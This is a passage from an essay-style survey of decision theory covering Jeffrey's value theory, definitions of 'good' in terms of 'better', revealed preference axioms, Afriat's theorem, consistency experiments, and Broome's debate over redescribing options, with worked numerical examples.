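
| Result | First person: probability | First person: value | Second person: probability | Second person: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Middling | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

The first person thinks the good and bad results are equally likely, while the second thinks the good result is three times as likely as the bad one. But both rank every proposition about the results the same way. For example, both value "good or bad" at 0, the same as "middling".

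*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions two ways to restore uniqueness: unbounded utilities, or judgements of comparative probability that don't come from preferences. Unbounded utilities work because the second person's probabilities are the first person's multiplied by 1 + V/2, where V is the first person's value. If values had no upper or lower limit, any such multiplier would be negative for some of them, and probabilities can't be negative. Savage's theorem gives unique probabilities, but only on the assumption that failed in Ida's case.

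The more famous objection comes from causal decision theorists, who hold that an act's value should depend on what it would bring about. Suppose a gene causes both heart disease and a taste for coffee, and coffee is harmless. Drinking coffee is then evidence of heart disease, so Jeffrey's formula can count against drinking it even though abstaining would protect nobody. Defenders reply that a person who already knows she craves coffee learns nothing more about her genes by drinking it. This reply may be right about coffee, but it depends on how well people know their own motives. In both the student's case and the coffee drinker's, the formula uses the probability of a result given an act, which is useful when the act affects the result but misleading when the act is only a sign of it.

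### Defining "good" and "bad"

Some philosophers have tried to define "good" and "bad" in terms of preference or betterness. In *The Fundamental Value Universal* (1919), Brogan proposed that something is good if its existence is better than its non-existence (p ≻ not-p), and bad if its non-existence is better (not-p ≻ p). He argued that "better" can't instead be defined in terms of "good" and "bad", because calling two things good doesn't rank them, and "more good" is already a comparison.

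Suppose Ida is certain to have a migraine today, either mild or severe. A mild migraine is better than the alternative, so it is good by this definition, which few people would accept. Brogan could reply that he regarded all facts of non-existence as equal in value, so the absence of a mild migraine is neutral whatever takes its place. But then the definition relies heavily on a neutral point. Von Wright used Brogan's definition in 1963, but by 1972 he thought that it conflicted with deep-rooted intuitions about value and that a better definition would have to compare things with a state without value.

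Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa proposed the best-known definition of this kind in 1966. They call a state of affairs indifferent if it is neither better nor worse than its negation. A state of affairs is good if it is better than some indifferent state, and bad if some indifferent state is better than it. For example, the number of stars being even is presumably indifferent, and a mild migraine is worse than that, so the migraine is bad.

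This answer depends on judging each state by itself. In Jeffrey's theory, the two definitions coincide as long as some proposition is indifferent. The value of Ida's overall prospects lies between V(p) and V(not-p), so p is better than its negation exactly when it is better than those prospects. An indifferent proposition has the same value as its negation, and therefore as the prospects. Both definitions then make "good" mean "better than expected", so the mild migraine again counts as good.

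A different problem with judging states by themselves is that some may be too incomplete to have a value. Zimmerman (1983), in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*, gives the example of Smith's being pleased. If Smith is pleased at Jones's pain, that may be bad, and it isn't clear what value being pleased has without its object. Under Chisholm and Sosa's definitions, a state that is neither better nor worse than anything counts as indifferent. Zimmerman instead requires a state to be better or worse than something before it can have any value, as Brogan had required for equality of value.

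Chisholm and Sosa's definition also needs at least one indifferent state. If everything were good to some degree, nothing would be indifferent, so by their definition nothing would be good. Erik Carlson later proposed definitions meant to avoid ruling out reasonable theories of value in this way, but Gustafsson (2016) rejects them in *Still Not ‘Good’ in Terms of ‘Better’*.

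## Inferring preferences from choices

The theories so far derive an agent's choices from its preferences. Economists often have to reason the other way, because they have only a record of what people chose. Samuelson's proposal of 1938 led to exact results about when such a record could have come from a single ranking. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) distinguish two traditions in this work. One studies consumers, whose income and the prices they face determine what they can buy. The other, simpler tradition lets any finite set of options be a menu.

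### From preferences to choices

A choice function states, for each menu of options, which of them the agent would choose. If it gives several options for one menu, the agent would be content with any of them. It must always give at least one. Ana prefers her bicycle to the tram and the bus, which she considers equally good, so her choice function is:

| Menu | What Ana would choose |
|---|---|
| Bicycle, tram, bus | Bicycle |
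| Bicycle, tram | Bicycle |
| Bicycle, bus | Bicycle |
| Tram, bus | Tram or bus |

This table comes from the rule of choosing every option that the agent weakly prefers to everything else on the menu. The rule works on any finite menu if her preferences are complete and contain no cycles. It fails for Leo, who can't rank law against the clarinet, because he weakly prefers neither career to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more lenient rule: choose every option that the agent doesn't rank below another on the menu. This rule lets Leo take either career, and it gives the same choices as the first when preferences are complete.

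The economist Amartya Sen identified two properties that such choices may have:

- Alpha: if the agent chooses an option from a menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu that contains it.
- Beta: if the agent chooses two options from a menu, then from any larger menu she chooses both of them or neither.

Ana's choices satisfy both alpha and beta. She takes the bicycle whether or not the bus is running, as alpha requires. When she has no bicycle, she is content with either the tram or the bus, so beta requires that they be both acceptable or both unacceptable when she has her bicycle back.

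Leo satisfies alpha but violates beta. He would choose either law or the clarinet if those were his only options. If law-plus, the same legal career with $1,000 more, is also available, he would choose law-plus or the clarinet but no longer plain law. A preferential gap can therefore show up as a violation of beta, but only if some menu includes the improved option.

Schenone (2023), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, gives an example in which alpha fails. A shopper takes apples over dates when those are the only fruits, and bananas or kiwis over dates too. But when all four fruits are available, the shopper would take either apples or dates. The shopper's choices from pairs form a complete and transitive ranking, but that ranking doesn't predict the choice from four. Leo has the opposite problem. His choices from pairs correctly predict his choice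 from all three careers, but they don't form a transitive ranking. (Some violations of alpha seem sensible, as when a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, and whether they really are violations depends on how one describes the options.)

### From choices back to a ranking

The main result, established by Kenneth Arrow in 1959 and Sen in 1971, is that if an agent's choice function covers every menu of options from a finite set, it satisfies alpha and beta exactly when some complete and transitive ranking generates it.

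One direction is easy. An option that ranks at least as high as everything on a menu still does so when the menu shrinks, which gives alpha. Two options that are both best on a small menu must be tied, so on a larger menu either both are best or neither is, which gives beta. The other direction constructs the ranking from the choices:

1. Let A ≽ B mean that the agent chooses A, perhaps along with B, from the menu of just those two. She chooses something from every pair, so the ranking is complete.
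2. Suppose A ≽ B and B ≽ C, and offer her all three. If she chooses C, then by alpha she also chooses C from B and C. She chooses B from that pair too, so by beta she chooses B from all three. In the same way, if she chooses B from all three, she also chooses A. She therefore chooses A whatever else she chooses, and by alpha she chooses A from A and C. So A ≽ C, and the ranking is transitive.
3. If she chooses X from a larger menu, then by alpha she chooses it from every pair on that menu, so X ranks at least as high as everything else there. Conversely, suppose X ranks that high and she chooses Y from the menu. By alpha she chooses Y from X and Y. She chooses X from that pair too, so by beta she also chooses X from the menu.

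Alpha and beta together are equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose the agent chooses A from some menu that also contains B. The weak axiom requires that whenever she chooses B from a menu containing A, she also chooses A.

The proof also shows how much an observer needs to know. Step 2 requires the agent's choices from every menu of two or three options, which means 165 menus for ten options and 1,330 for twenty. The observer must also know every option the agent would have been content with, although people usually take just one, and the agent's preferences must stay the same throughout. Experimenters can offer people such small menus, but He (2012), in *A Generalization of Sen's Unification Theorem*, objects that nobody observes them in real life, and derives similar results for other collections of menus.

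### What a purchase reveals

A consumer's menu is a budget, which contains every bundle of goods the consumer can afford. An observer who knows the prices and the purchase can work out what else the same money would have bought. If a consumer buys A when B would have cost no more, economists infer that the consumer weakly prefers A to B. If B would have cost less, they infer a strict preference, because the consumer could have bought B and spent the change on a little more of everything. This second inference assumes that the consumer always prefers more to less.

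Samuelson's weak axiom applies the earlier condition to budgets. If a consumer buys bundle A when a different bundle B would have cost no more, the consumer must not buy B when A would have cost no more.

Suppose Omar buys apples and pears, and (4, 1) means four kilos of apples and one of pears. In week 1, apples cost 2 euros a kilo and pears cost 1. In week 2, the prices are reversed.

| | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (1, 4) | Omar buys |
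|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, prices (2, 1) | 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6 | (4, 1) |
| Week 2, prices (1, 2) | 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 | 1 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 | (1, 4) |

In week 1 he buys (4, 1) even though (1, 4) would have cost 3 euros less, so he seems to prefer (4, 1). In week 2 he buys (1, 4) even though (4, 1) is cheaper, which suggests the opposite preference. No fixed ranking explains both purchases if he prefers more fruit to less.

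If he instead buys (1, 4) in week 1 and (4, 1) in week 2, he spends 6 euros each week, and the other bundle would have cost 9. The conflict disappears, and he buys more of whichever fruit is cheaper. But these purchases don't reveal which bundle he prefers, because the one he didn't buy always cost more than he spent.

### Longer chains and ties

Purchases can conflict even if no two of them do. Suppose a shopper buys one portion of food each week at these prices.

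| | Fish | Cheese | Eggs | What the shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Fish |
| Week 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Cheese |
| Week 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Eggs |

The shopper takes fish when cheese is cheaper, cheese when eggs are cheaper, and eggs when fish is cheaper. These preferences form a cycle, like those of Mr. S., but the choices satisfy the weak axiom. For example, the shopper takes eggs over fish in week 3 but never takes fish over eggs, because eggs cost too much in week 1, when the shopper takes fish.

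In 1950 Houthakker proposed the strong axiom to exclude such circles. Suppose a chain of purchases leads from A to a different bundle B, with each bundle bought when the next would have cost no more. The axiom rules out any such chain from B back to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference* explains why economists need this extra condition for purchases but not for menus. The weak axiom guarantees transitivity when there are choices from every pair and triple, but nobody can observe a shopper under every combination of prices and income. With only two goods, however, any circle contains two purchases that violate the weak axiom.

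The strong axiom is too strict when a consumer is indifferent between bundles. Suppose apples and pears both cost 1 euro, and Omar buys 3 apples and 1 pear one week, then 1 apple and 3 pears the next. Each bundle costs 4 euros in both weeks, so his purchases violate the weak and strong axioms, even though they make sense if he likes the two bundles equally. The generalised axiom, which Hal Varian formulated in 1982, allows these purchases. It requires only that if a chain of purchases leads from A to B, the consumer never buys B when A would have cost strictly less.

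### Afriat's theorem

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the generalised axiom is all that one can demand of a finite set of purchases. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, state the theorem as an equivalence between three claims:

- There is a continuous, concave utility function, increasing in every good, for which each purchase was a best affordable bundle.
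- The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
- Each purchase i can have a number Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ such that, for every pair of purchases i and j, Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ).

Here xᵢ is the bundle in purchase i, pⱼ is the list of prices at purchase j, and pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) is how much more bundle i would have cost than bundle j at those prices. We can interpret Uᵢ as the utility of bundle i and λⱼ as the utility of an extra euro at purchase j. The inequality then means that the utility of bundle i exceeds that of bundle j by at most the utility of the extra money bundle i would have cost.

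Omar's original purchases can't satisfy these inequalities. In week 1 his second bundle would have cost 3 euros less than his first, so U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁. In week 2 his first bundle would have cost 3 euros less, so U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

After the swap, each bundle would have cost 3 euros more in the other week. The inequalities then hold if both utilities are 0 and both λs are 1. These numbers yield a utility function in which the utility of a kilos of apples and b kilos of pears is the smaller of 2a + b − 6 and a + 2b − 6. In week 1 Omar can't spend more than 6 euros, so 2a + b − 6 is at most 0. His utility is therefore at most 0, and (1, 4) reaches that maximum. The same reasoning applies to (4, 1) in week 2. With more purchases the calculation is longer, but a computer can do it by standard linear programming.

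Some familiar assumptions about consumers therefore cannot be tested with a finite set of purchases at fixed prices. One is Hicks and Allen's assumption that the marginal rate of substitution rises as a person gives up more of a good. Any consumer who maximises an increasing utility function satisfies the generalised axiom, so by Afriat's theorem a concave utility function fits the same purchases. Under a concave function the rate never falls, so the purchases cannot show that it ever does. They also cannot identify a single ranking, because many different utility functions fit them.

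### Measuring how far choices conflict

One mistake in a hundred purchases can violate the generalised axiom, so researchers also measure how serious the violations are. Afriat's efficiency index does this by ignoring small savings. For a given fraction e, researchers infer a strict preference for A over B only if B would have cost less than e times what the consumer spent on A. The index is the largest e at which the inferred preferences don't conflict.

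Each of Omar's original purchases cost 9 euros when the other bundle would have cost 6, two-thirds as much. The conflict remains at any e above 2/3 and disappears at 2/3, so his index is 2/3. One can interpret this as Omar wasting up to a third of his budget. In week 1 he spent 9 euros on (4, 1) when 6 euros would have bought the bundle he chose over it in week 2.

The money pump index instead measures how much a trader could make from the conflict. The trader could buy each of Omar's bundles for 6 euros in the week when it is cheap and sell it to him for 9 in the other week, making a total profit of 6 euros, or a third of the 18 Omar spends. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example of three purchases with three overlapping circles, worth 25%, 12.5% and 20% of the spending in each. The average is about 19%. The efficiency index for the same purchases is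 7/9, because it depends only on the worst circle.

Averaging over all circles soon becomes impractical, since 25 purchases allow more than a trillion circles of ten purchases, so Kader estimates the average by sampling. For 396 households with inconsistent supermarket purchases, the estimates took seconds and closely matched those from an older shortcut that counts only circles of up to four purchases.

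### Experiments with budgets

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person faced 25 budgets and divided points between two accounts, each equally likely to be the one that paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts varied at random, so adding a point to one might mean giving up two in the other. The efficiency index averaged 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the conflicts in a person's choices. Younger, richer and better educated people scored higher, as did men. The largest gap, between young and old, was 5.1 percentage points.

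A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education. Choi and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. Their main estimate comes from only 517 households and is fairly imprecise, but it hardly changed when they controlled for past income.

Consistency alone doesn't make choices sensible. Someone who put every point into the first account, whatever the prices, would score a perfect 1. But the accounts were equally likely to pay, so this person would often buy the more expensive of two equally good chances. To detect such behaviour, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts and their prices reversed, and recalculated the index. The average fell to 0.733.

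Tests with more budgets are harder to pass. *Ever since Ellsberg* analyses 154 people who each divided their money among three assets fifty times, twice as often as the Dutch panel. Only 20 had no conflicts, although at least two-thirds had an efficiency index above 0.9. The subjects knew the probability of only one of the three states, but they were about as consistent as subjects in a matching experiment who knew all three.

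In that matching experiment, Quah (2025) and co-authors compared violations of the different axioms of expected utility. For the vast majority of subjects, violations of independence were small compared with violations of a complete and transitive ranking, or of the principle that better chances of better prizes are preferable. Most experiments on expected utility since Allais have focused on independence, but these results suggest that the more basic axioms, which most rival theories keep, describe many people's choices less well than independence does.

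### The same people in a shop

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared experimental choices with real purchases. They had 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain divide money between two accounts, much as the Dutch panel did, and matched each person's choices with their purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months.

| | Experiment | Supermarket |
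|---|---|---|
| Number of budgets | 22 | 24 |
| Average efficiency index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| People with no conflicts | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Simulated random scores above 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| People distinguishable from reshuffled choices | 77% | 23% |

The two averages are nearly identical, but a person's score in the experiment did not predict their score in the supermarket. In a second experiment with 302 people, scores for risky choices correlated at 0.41 with scores for sharing money with a stranger and at 0.31 with scores for buying food. Consistency therefore seems to carry over between similar experimental tasks but not from experiments to the supermarket. This counts against treating one experimental score as a measure of general ability, although it doesn't explain away the link with wealth.

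The last row of the table comes from a stricter test. Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets, reshuffled the shares the person had spent on each good, and checked whether the real choices were more consistent than at least 95% of the reshuffled ones. Most supermarket shoppers failed this test despite their high scores. Someone who spends nearly the same share on meat every month will score well however those shares are shuffled, so the high score is weak evidence that they respond to prices as a utility maximiser would.

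Conflicts in the supermarket data needn't be mistakes either. People's tastes change with the seasons, and their rankings may not stay fixed over two years. Chen and colleagues also had to treat all meat as one good with an average price, so a shopper who switches from pork to beef appears to face a higher price for meat. The four indices they compared mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.81, so a different index would not solve these problems.

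Differences between groups can also depend on the measure. In *The development gap in economic rationality of future elites*, Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues (2023) found that elite students in the United States scored substantially higher than elite students in Africa on paid choices of this kind, but the gap was much smaller than on a standard, unpaid test of cognitive ability.

### How much a test can detect

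A test is informative only if inconsistent people are likely to fail it. Suppose Omar has 9 euros each week and chooses at random among the bundles that cost exactly 9 euros. His two budget lines cross at (3, 3). His choices conflict only if he buys more than three kilos of apples in week 1 and more than three kilos of pears in week 2. Each of these ranges covers a third of its budget line, so the probability of a conflict is 1/9, and he passes the test eight times out of nine even though he has no preferences.

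In a similar example with two budgets, Crawford and Tian find that random choices pass 40 times out of 49. If one budget lies entirely inside the other, every pair of choices passes. This problem is common in household data, because when incomes grow faster than relative prices change, each year's budget may contain the previous year's.

Observing more purchases makes a revealed preference test harder to pass by luck, but perhaps not hard enough. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2022) compares a shopper whose ten purchases pass the test to a student who guesses every answer in a ten-question multiple-choice exam and passes by luck. Researchers usually judge a test by how often random choices would fail it, an approach dating to Gary Becker in 1962 and Stephen Bronars in 1987. In 2013 James Andreoni and colleagues suggested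 drawing the random choices from those that people actually make, to make the comparison more realistic.

Crawford and Tian prove that random choices become almost certain to pass the test as the number of goods rises, as long as relative prices keep varying and the number of purchases is fixed. In a circle, each bundle was affordable when the consumer bought the one before. Every possible circle has a step at which prices, relative to what the consumer spends, are higher on average than at the next purchase. The next bundle is then affordable only if it is concentrated on the goods that were relatively cheap. Random spending over many goods is rarely so concentrated, for the same reason that a thousand coin tosses rarely give 700 heads.

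Their simulations, based on the spread of prices in American grocery data, suggest that this happens quickly. With ten purchases, random choices pass more than 90% of the time once there are nine goods, and 99.96% of the time with 24 goods. Even with fifty purchases, the pass rate reaches 95% by twenty goods.

Researchers can make the test stricter by assuming that people's preferences within one group of goods don't depend on what they have from other groups. If the 24 goods form six groups of four, at most 7% of random choices pass. But a consumer can fail this test and still have consistent preferences. For example, someone who wants butter only when there is bread may fail if the two are in different groups.

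Experimenters can choose the budgets themselves. Hammond and Traub (2012), in *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference*, point out that a powerful test with two goods needs a budget line through two bundles the person has already chosen. They gave 41 students 16 groups of problems based on this idea. With more goods, adapting budgets to earlier choices can weaken the test. Crawford and Tian simulated a different design, in which each new budget line passes through the last bundle chosen. With ten goods and twenty purchases, random choices passed 97% of the time, compared with 77% when the budgets did not depend on earlier choices.

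Gauthier and colleagues ask how many purchases must be observed to detect a given departure from utility maximisation. They assume that small changes in prices and income produce only small changes in what a person buys. If a person's behaviour is far from that of every utility maximiser, their purchases from enough randomly chosen budgets will then reveal this with high probability. The number of budgets required depends on how sharply purchases can respond to prices, which researchers seldom know.

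## How finely the options must be described

Alpha compares an agent's choices from two menus that share an option, so anyone who applies it must first decide what counts as the same option. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that we cannot tell whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing something besides the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

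Two of his examples have become standard. In one, a dinner guest named Erna doesn't want to take the last piece of fruit. In the other, someone is visiting a distant acquaintance.

| | Menu | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Erna | An apple or nothing | Nothing |
| Erna | An apple, an orange or nothing | The apple |
| The visitor | Staying for tea or going home | Tea |
| The visitor | Tea, cocaine or going home | Going home |

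Both people violate alpha, and therefore also the weak axiom of revealed preference. Erna takes the apple from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, and the visitor does the same with going home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the visitor violates beta, but this seems to be a slip, since the visitor chooses only one option from the smaller menu.

Neither person seems confused. The orange lets Erna take an apple without emptying the bowl, and the visitor learns something about the house from the offer of cocaine. Luce and Raiffa had made a similar point in 1957 about restaurants, where an unexpected dish on the menu can change a customer's opinion of the place and so of the other dishes. An option can also matter because a person can refuse it. For example, someone can fast in protest only if they could have eaten.

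### Describing the options again

Erna's violation disappears if "taking the last piece of fruit" and "taking an apple and leaving an orange" are different options. She can then have a single ranking:

an apple, leaving an orange ≻ nothing ≻ the last piece of fruit.

The apple on her first menu is now a different option from the apple on her second, so alpha no longer requires her to treat them alike.

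The visitor's case also involves uncertainty. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, distinguish the items on the menu from their consequences, and suppose that the visitor prefers tea in a house without cocaine to going home, and going home to tea in a house with cocaine. Say these three outcomes are worth 10, 0 and −50. If the visitor thinks that one acquaintance in a hundred keeps cocaine, accepting tea is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, so they stay. Once the host offers cocaine, tea is worth −50 and the visitor leaves, although their ranking of the consequences hasn't changed.

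Bossert and Suzumura leave Erna's options as they were and add a norm that forbids some options on some menus. If the norm forbids taking the last piece of fruit, "nothing" is the only permitted choice on her first menu, so choosing it doesn't reveal that she prefers "nothing" to an apple. Her choices are consistent if a single ranking explains what she chooses from the permitted options on each menu.

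Bossert and Suzumura allow any system of norms that leaves at least one option permitted on every menu. An observer could therefore invent a norm for each menu that forbids everything the agent didn't choose. Any behaviour would then be consistent with indifference between all the options. To avoid this, the observer needs evidence of the norm other than the choices the norm is supposed to explain, much as Sen argued.

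### How to excuse any circle

Redescription can also rescue circular preferences. In an example by the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains just to stay in. (Choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured.) His preferences stop running in a circle if staying at home counts as two options:

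home, having turned down Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having turned down the mountains.

That seems a fair account of Maurice. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) then applies the same treatment to Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different options, his preferences are transitive too.

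The method works for any cycle of preferences, and for choices from larger menus as well. If every option's description includes the menu it came from, no option appears on two menus, so no choices can violate alpha, beta or the weak axiom.

When options are described coarsely, sensible people like Erna and Maurice violate the axioms, but if people may redescribe their options without limit, the axioms don't rule out any preferences.

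This is especially awkward for what Broome calls the moderate Humean view. On this view, no preference is irrational by itself, however self-destructive or odd, and rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another. If every set of preferences can be counted as consistent, the view places no limits on what a person can rationally prefer.

### Disappointment in the Allais problem

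Redescribing the outcomes can reconcile the Allais preferences with independence. The contradiction between choosing A over B and D over C depended on giving "nothing" the same utility in every gamble. But someone who draws ticket 1 in B misses out on a prize they had a 99% chance of winning, whereas in D they had only a 10% chance. If the disappointment would be much worse in B, one can treat winning nothing in B and winning nothing in D as different outcomes.

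Suppose ordinary "nothing" has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 1.2. Let x be the utility of getting nothing in B.

- C is worth 0.11 × 1 = 0.11, and D is worth 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12.
- A is worth 1, and B is worth 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01x = 1.01 + 0.01x.

This person prefers D to C, and prefers A to B if x is below −1. The disappointment must therefore outweigh the benefit of gaining a million, which may be true of some people. Regret about what the other gamble would have paid on the same ticket explains the pattern less well, because ticket 1 pays a million in both A and C.

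Buchak's cautious agents care about whether a gamble guarantees a million, and they need not expect to feel disappointment or anything else. To include this concern in the outcomes, one would have to describe ticket 1 in B as "nothing, from a gamble that otherwise guaranteed a million", and it is hard to see where such additions should stop.

If every outcome's description names the whole gamble, independence rules nothing out. When someone ranks a finite list of gambles completely and transitively, we can number the gambles so that better ones get higher numbers, and use each gamble's number as the utility of all its outcomes. Each gamble's expected utility is then an average of identical numbers, so it equals the gamble's number, and the person maximises expected utility whatever the ranking was.

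### Broome's limit on redescription

Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In another version of the rule, people may distinguish outcomes as they please but must be indifferent between any two that do not differ in this way. He thought the two versions were equivalent.

If turning down the mountains really is cowardly, that makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may count staying at home after turning them down as a different option from staying at home otherwise. A Fiat share is no better or worse because someone also offered a Volkswagen share, so Herb cannot count it as two options, and his preferences remain circular. Erna and the disappointed gambler may presumably distinguish their options, since wanting to avoid rudeness or an unpleasant feeling is not irrational.

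Applying the rule requires judging which preferences are rational before checking the axioms. A theory that was supposed to concern only the form of preferences therefore depends on claims about what is worth caring about. Broome accepted this consequence and used it to argue against Hume. In a passage quoted in Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018), he concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

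The rule can also be hard to apply. Filipović gives Maurice a different reason for not staying at home. He would watch a documentary about mountains there, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is unclear whether this makes staying at home worse in Broome's sense. If feeling silly counts, Herb's hatred of certain pairings might count as well, and Broome would need a list of rationally permissible feelings. If it doesn't, Maurice may ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

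Standards also vary between places, so an act that is cowardly in one community may be prudent in another. Two people with the same preferences and reasons could therefore differ in rationality. The facts about their options would differ too, which makes this less of a problem, but nobody could tell from a person's preferences alone whether that person is rational.

### Letting the agent decide

The main alternative is to accept whatever distinctions the agent actually cares about. Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, is sympathetic to the Humean view and would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering because of how that choice relates to staying at home. If Maurice hasn't noticed the circle, or has noticed it but doesn't care about the relation, his preferences are irrational.

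Filipović objects that this is far too permissive, because people with circular preferences can usually cite some reason for them, and Herb does care which shares appear together. I think the description of Herb is ambiguous, though. If he wants only the highest return, the pairing doesn't matter to him, and he is inconsistent by his own standard. If he also wants to avoid pairings he hates, he has a second aim, and his preferences are eccentric but intelligible.

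In a variant, Herb thinks that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. Here a Humean can criticise his beliefs without judging his desires, because Fiat can't earn more than Renault, Renault more than Volkswagen, and Volkswagen more than Fiat.

Mamou argues that decision theory already assumes a description that includes everything the agent cares about, and that choosing the description belongs to a separate theory. He illustrates the division with a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and subjects choose between programmes to combat it in two differently worded versions of the problem.

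| Version | Certain result | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is |
| Second | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do |

People usually choose the certain result in the first version and the gamble in the second. Theorists usually call this inconsistent because the numbers of survivors and deaths are the same in both. That judgment assumes that the subjects care only about those numbers, and that "saved" and "not dead" mean the same to them. Mamou's division of labour makes the assumption explicit, but it relies on a theory that nobody has yet supplied to answer the hardest question.

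Jeffrey's theory gives a value to coarse and fine propositions alike but, as Mamou points out, it does not determine whether Maurice was entitled to distinguish two kinds of staying at home. Suppose he values home without cowardice at 3, Rome at 2, mountaineering at 1 and home with cowardice at 0. If he thinks it equally likely that staying at home would or wouldn't be cowardly, "staying at home" is worth 1.5, between Rome and mountaineering, and his coarse preferences don't form a circle. He still chooses in a circle, because he learns from each offer whether staying at home would be cowardly.

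### Comparisons that nobody can offer

Maurice's finer list has four options and therefore six pairs, but only three of the pairs can ever be a menu.

| Pair | Can anyone offer it? |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome; or Rome | Yes |
| Rome; or mountaineering | Yes |
| Mountaineering; or home, having turned down the mountains | Yes |
| Home, having turned down Rome; or mountaineering | No |
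| Rome; or home, having turned down the mountains | No |
| Home, having turned down Rome; or home, having turned down the mountains | No |

If someone offers Maurice a choice between home and mountaineering, staying at home means turning down the mountains. He can't choose to have turned down Rome instead. Any three of the four options include at least one pair that he can't be offered, so his choices between pairs can never show that his finer preferences violate transitivity. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a more ordinary reason for fine descriptions, observing that even a model of someone's choice between coffee and tea in the morning may need to include an important meeting.

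Dreier accepts that Maurice must have preferences he could never act on. He calls them "non-practical" and thinks that people can discover them by imagination. Maurice can ask himself whether he would rather stay at home than climb if there were nothing cowardly about it. His ranking is transitive if and only if he would. The axioms therefore still rule out some rankings, although the evidence must come from what Maurice says or thinks. Savage's theory relies on similar comparisons, since it requires preferences between acts that nobody could perform.

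Mamou doubts that this test picks out the right people. Mauricette has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice, but for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. She would rather ski than stay at home even if the alternative to home had been Rome, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her preferences make just as much sense. Dreier could instead test the two kinds of Rome, one where she could have stayed at home and one where she couldn't. He would then have to know in advance which option to divide, or test every division, which would soon require a great many imaginary comparisons.

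Some distinctions are easier to test because the relevant feature can vary while the menu stays the same. Erna's host could mention a crate of apples in the kitchen. If Erna then takes the apple from the bowl, her explanation gains support, and if she still declines, politeness about the last piece was probably not her reason. Similarly, if Maurice had just returned from a dangerous climb, nobody would call him a coward, so one could see whether he then prefers home to the mountains. No such test exists for a distinction that consists only in which other option was available, as in "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen".

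### Keeping the descriptions coarse

Finer descriptions don't protect Maurice from a money pump. He starts with a mountaineering trip, pays to exchange it for Rome, then pays again to stay at home. The trader now offers him the mountains. Staying at home has become cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up with the trip he started with. Broome thinks this is no evidence against Maurice, because the trader took something from him by making the offer, like a thief who steals a man's shirt and sells it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader used no deception or special knowledge, and that if obeying the axioms has any practical benefit, it should be protection against trades like these.

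Broome's reply seems right about whether Maurice is confused, since the last offer does make his position worse by his own standards. But it creates a problem for defenders of transitivity who rely on the money pump. The pump requires options that can be traded, such as trips and shares, and "home, having turned down Rome" can't be. So if transitivity applies only to finely described options, the money pump gives little support to it.

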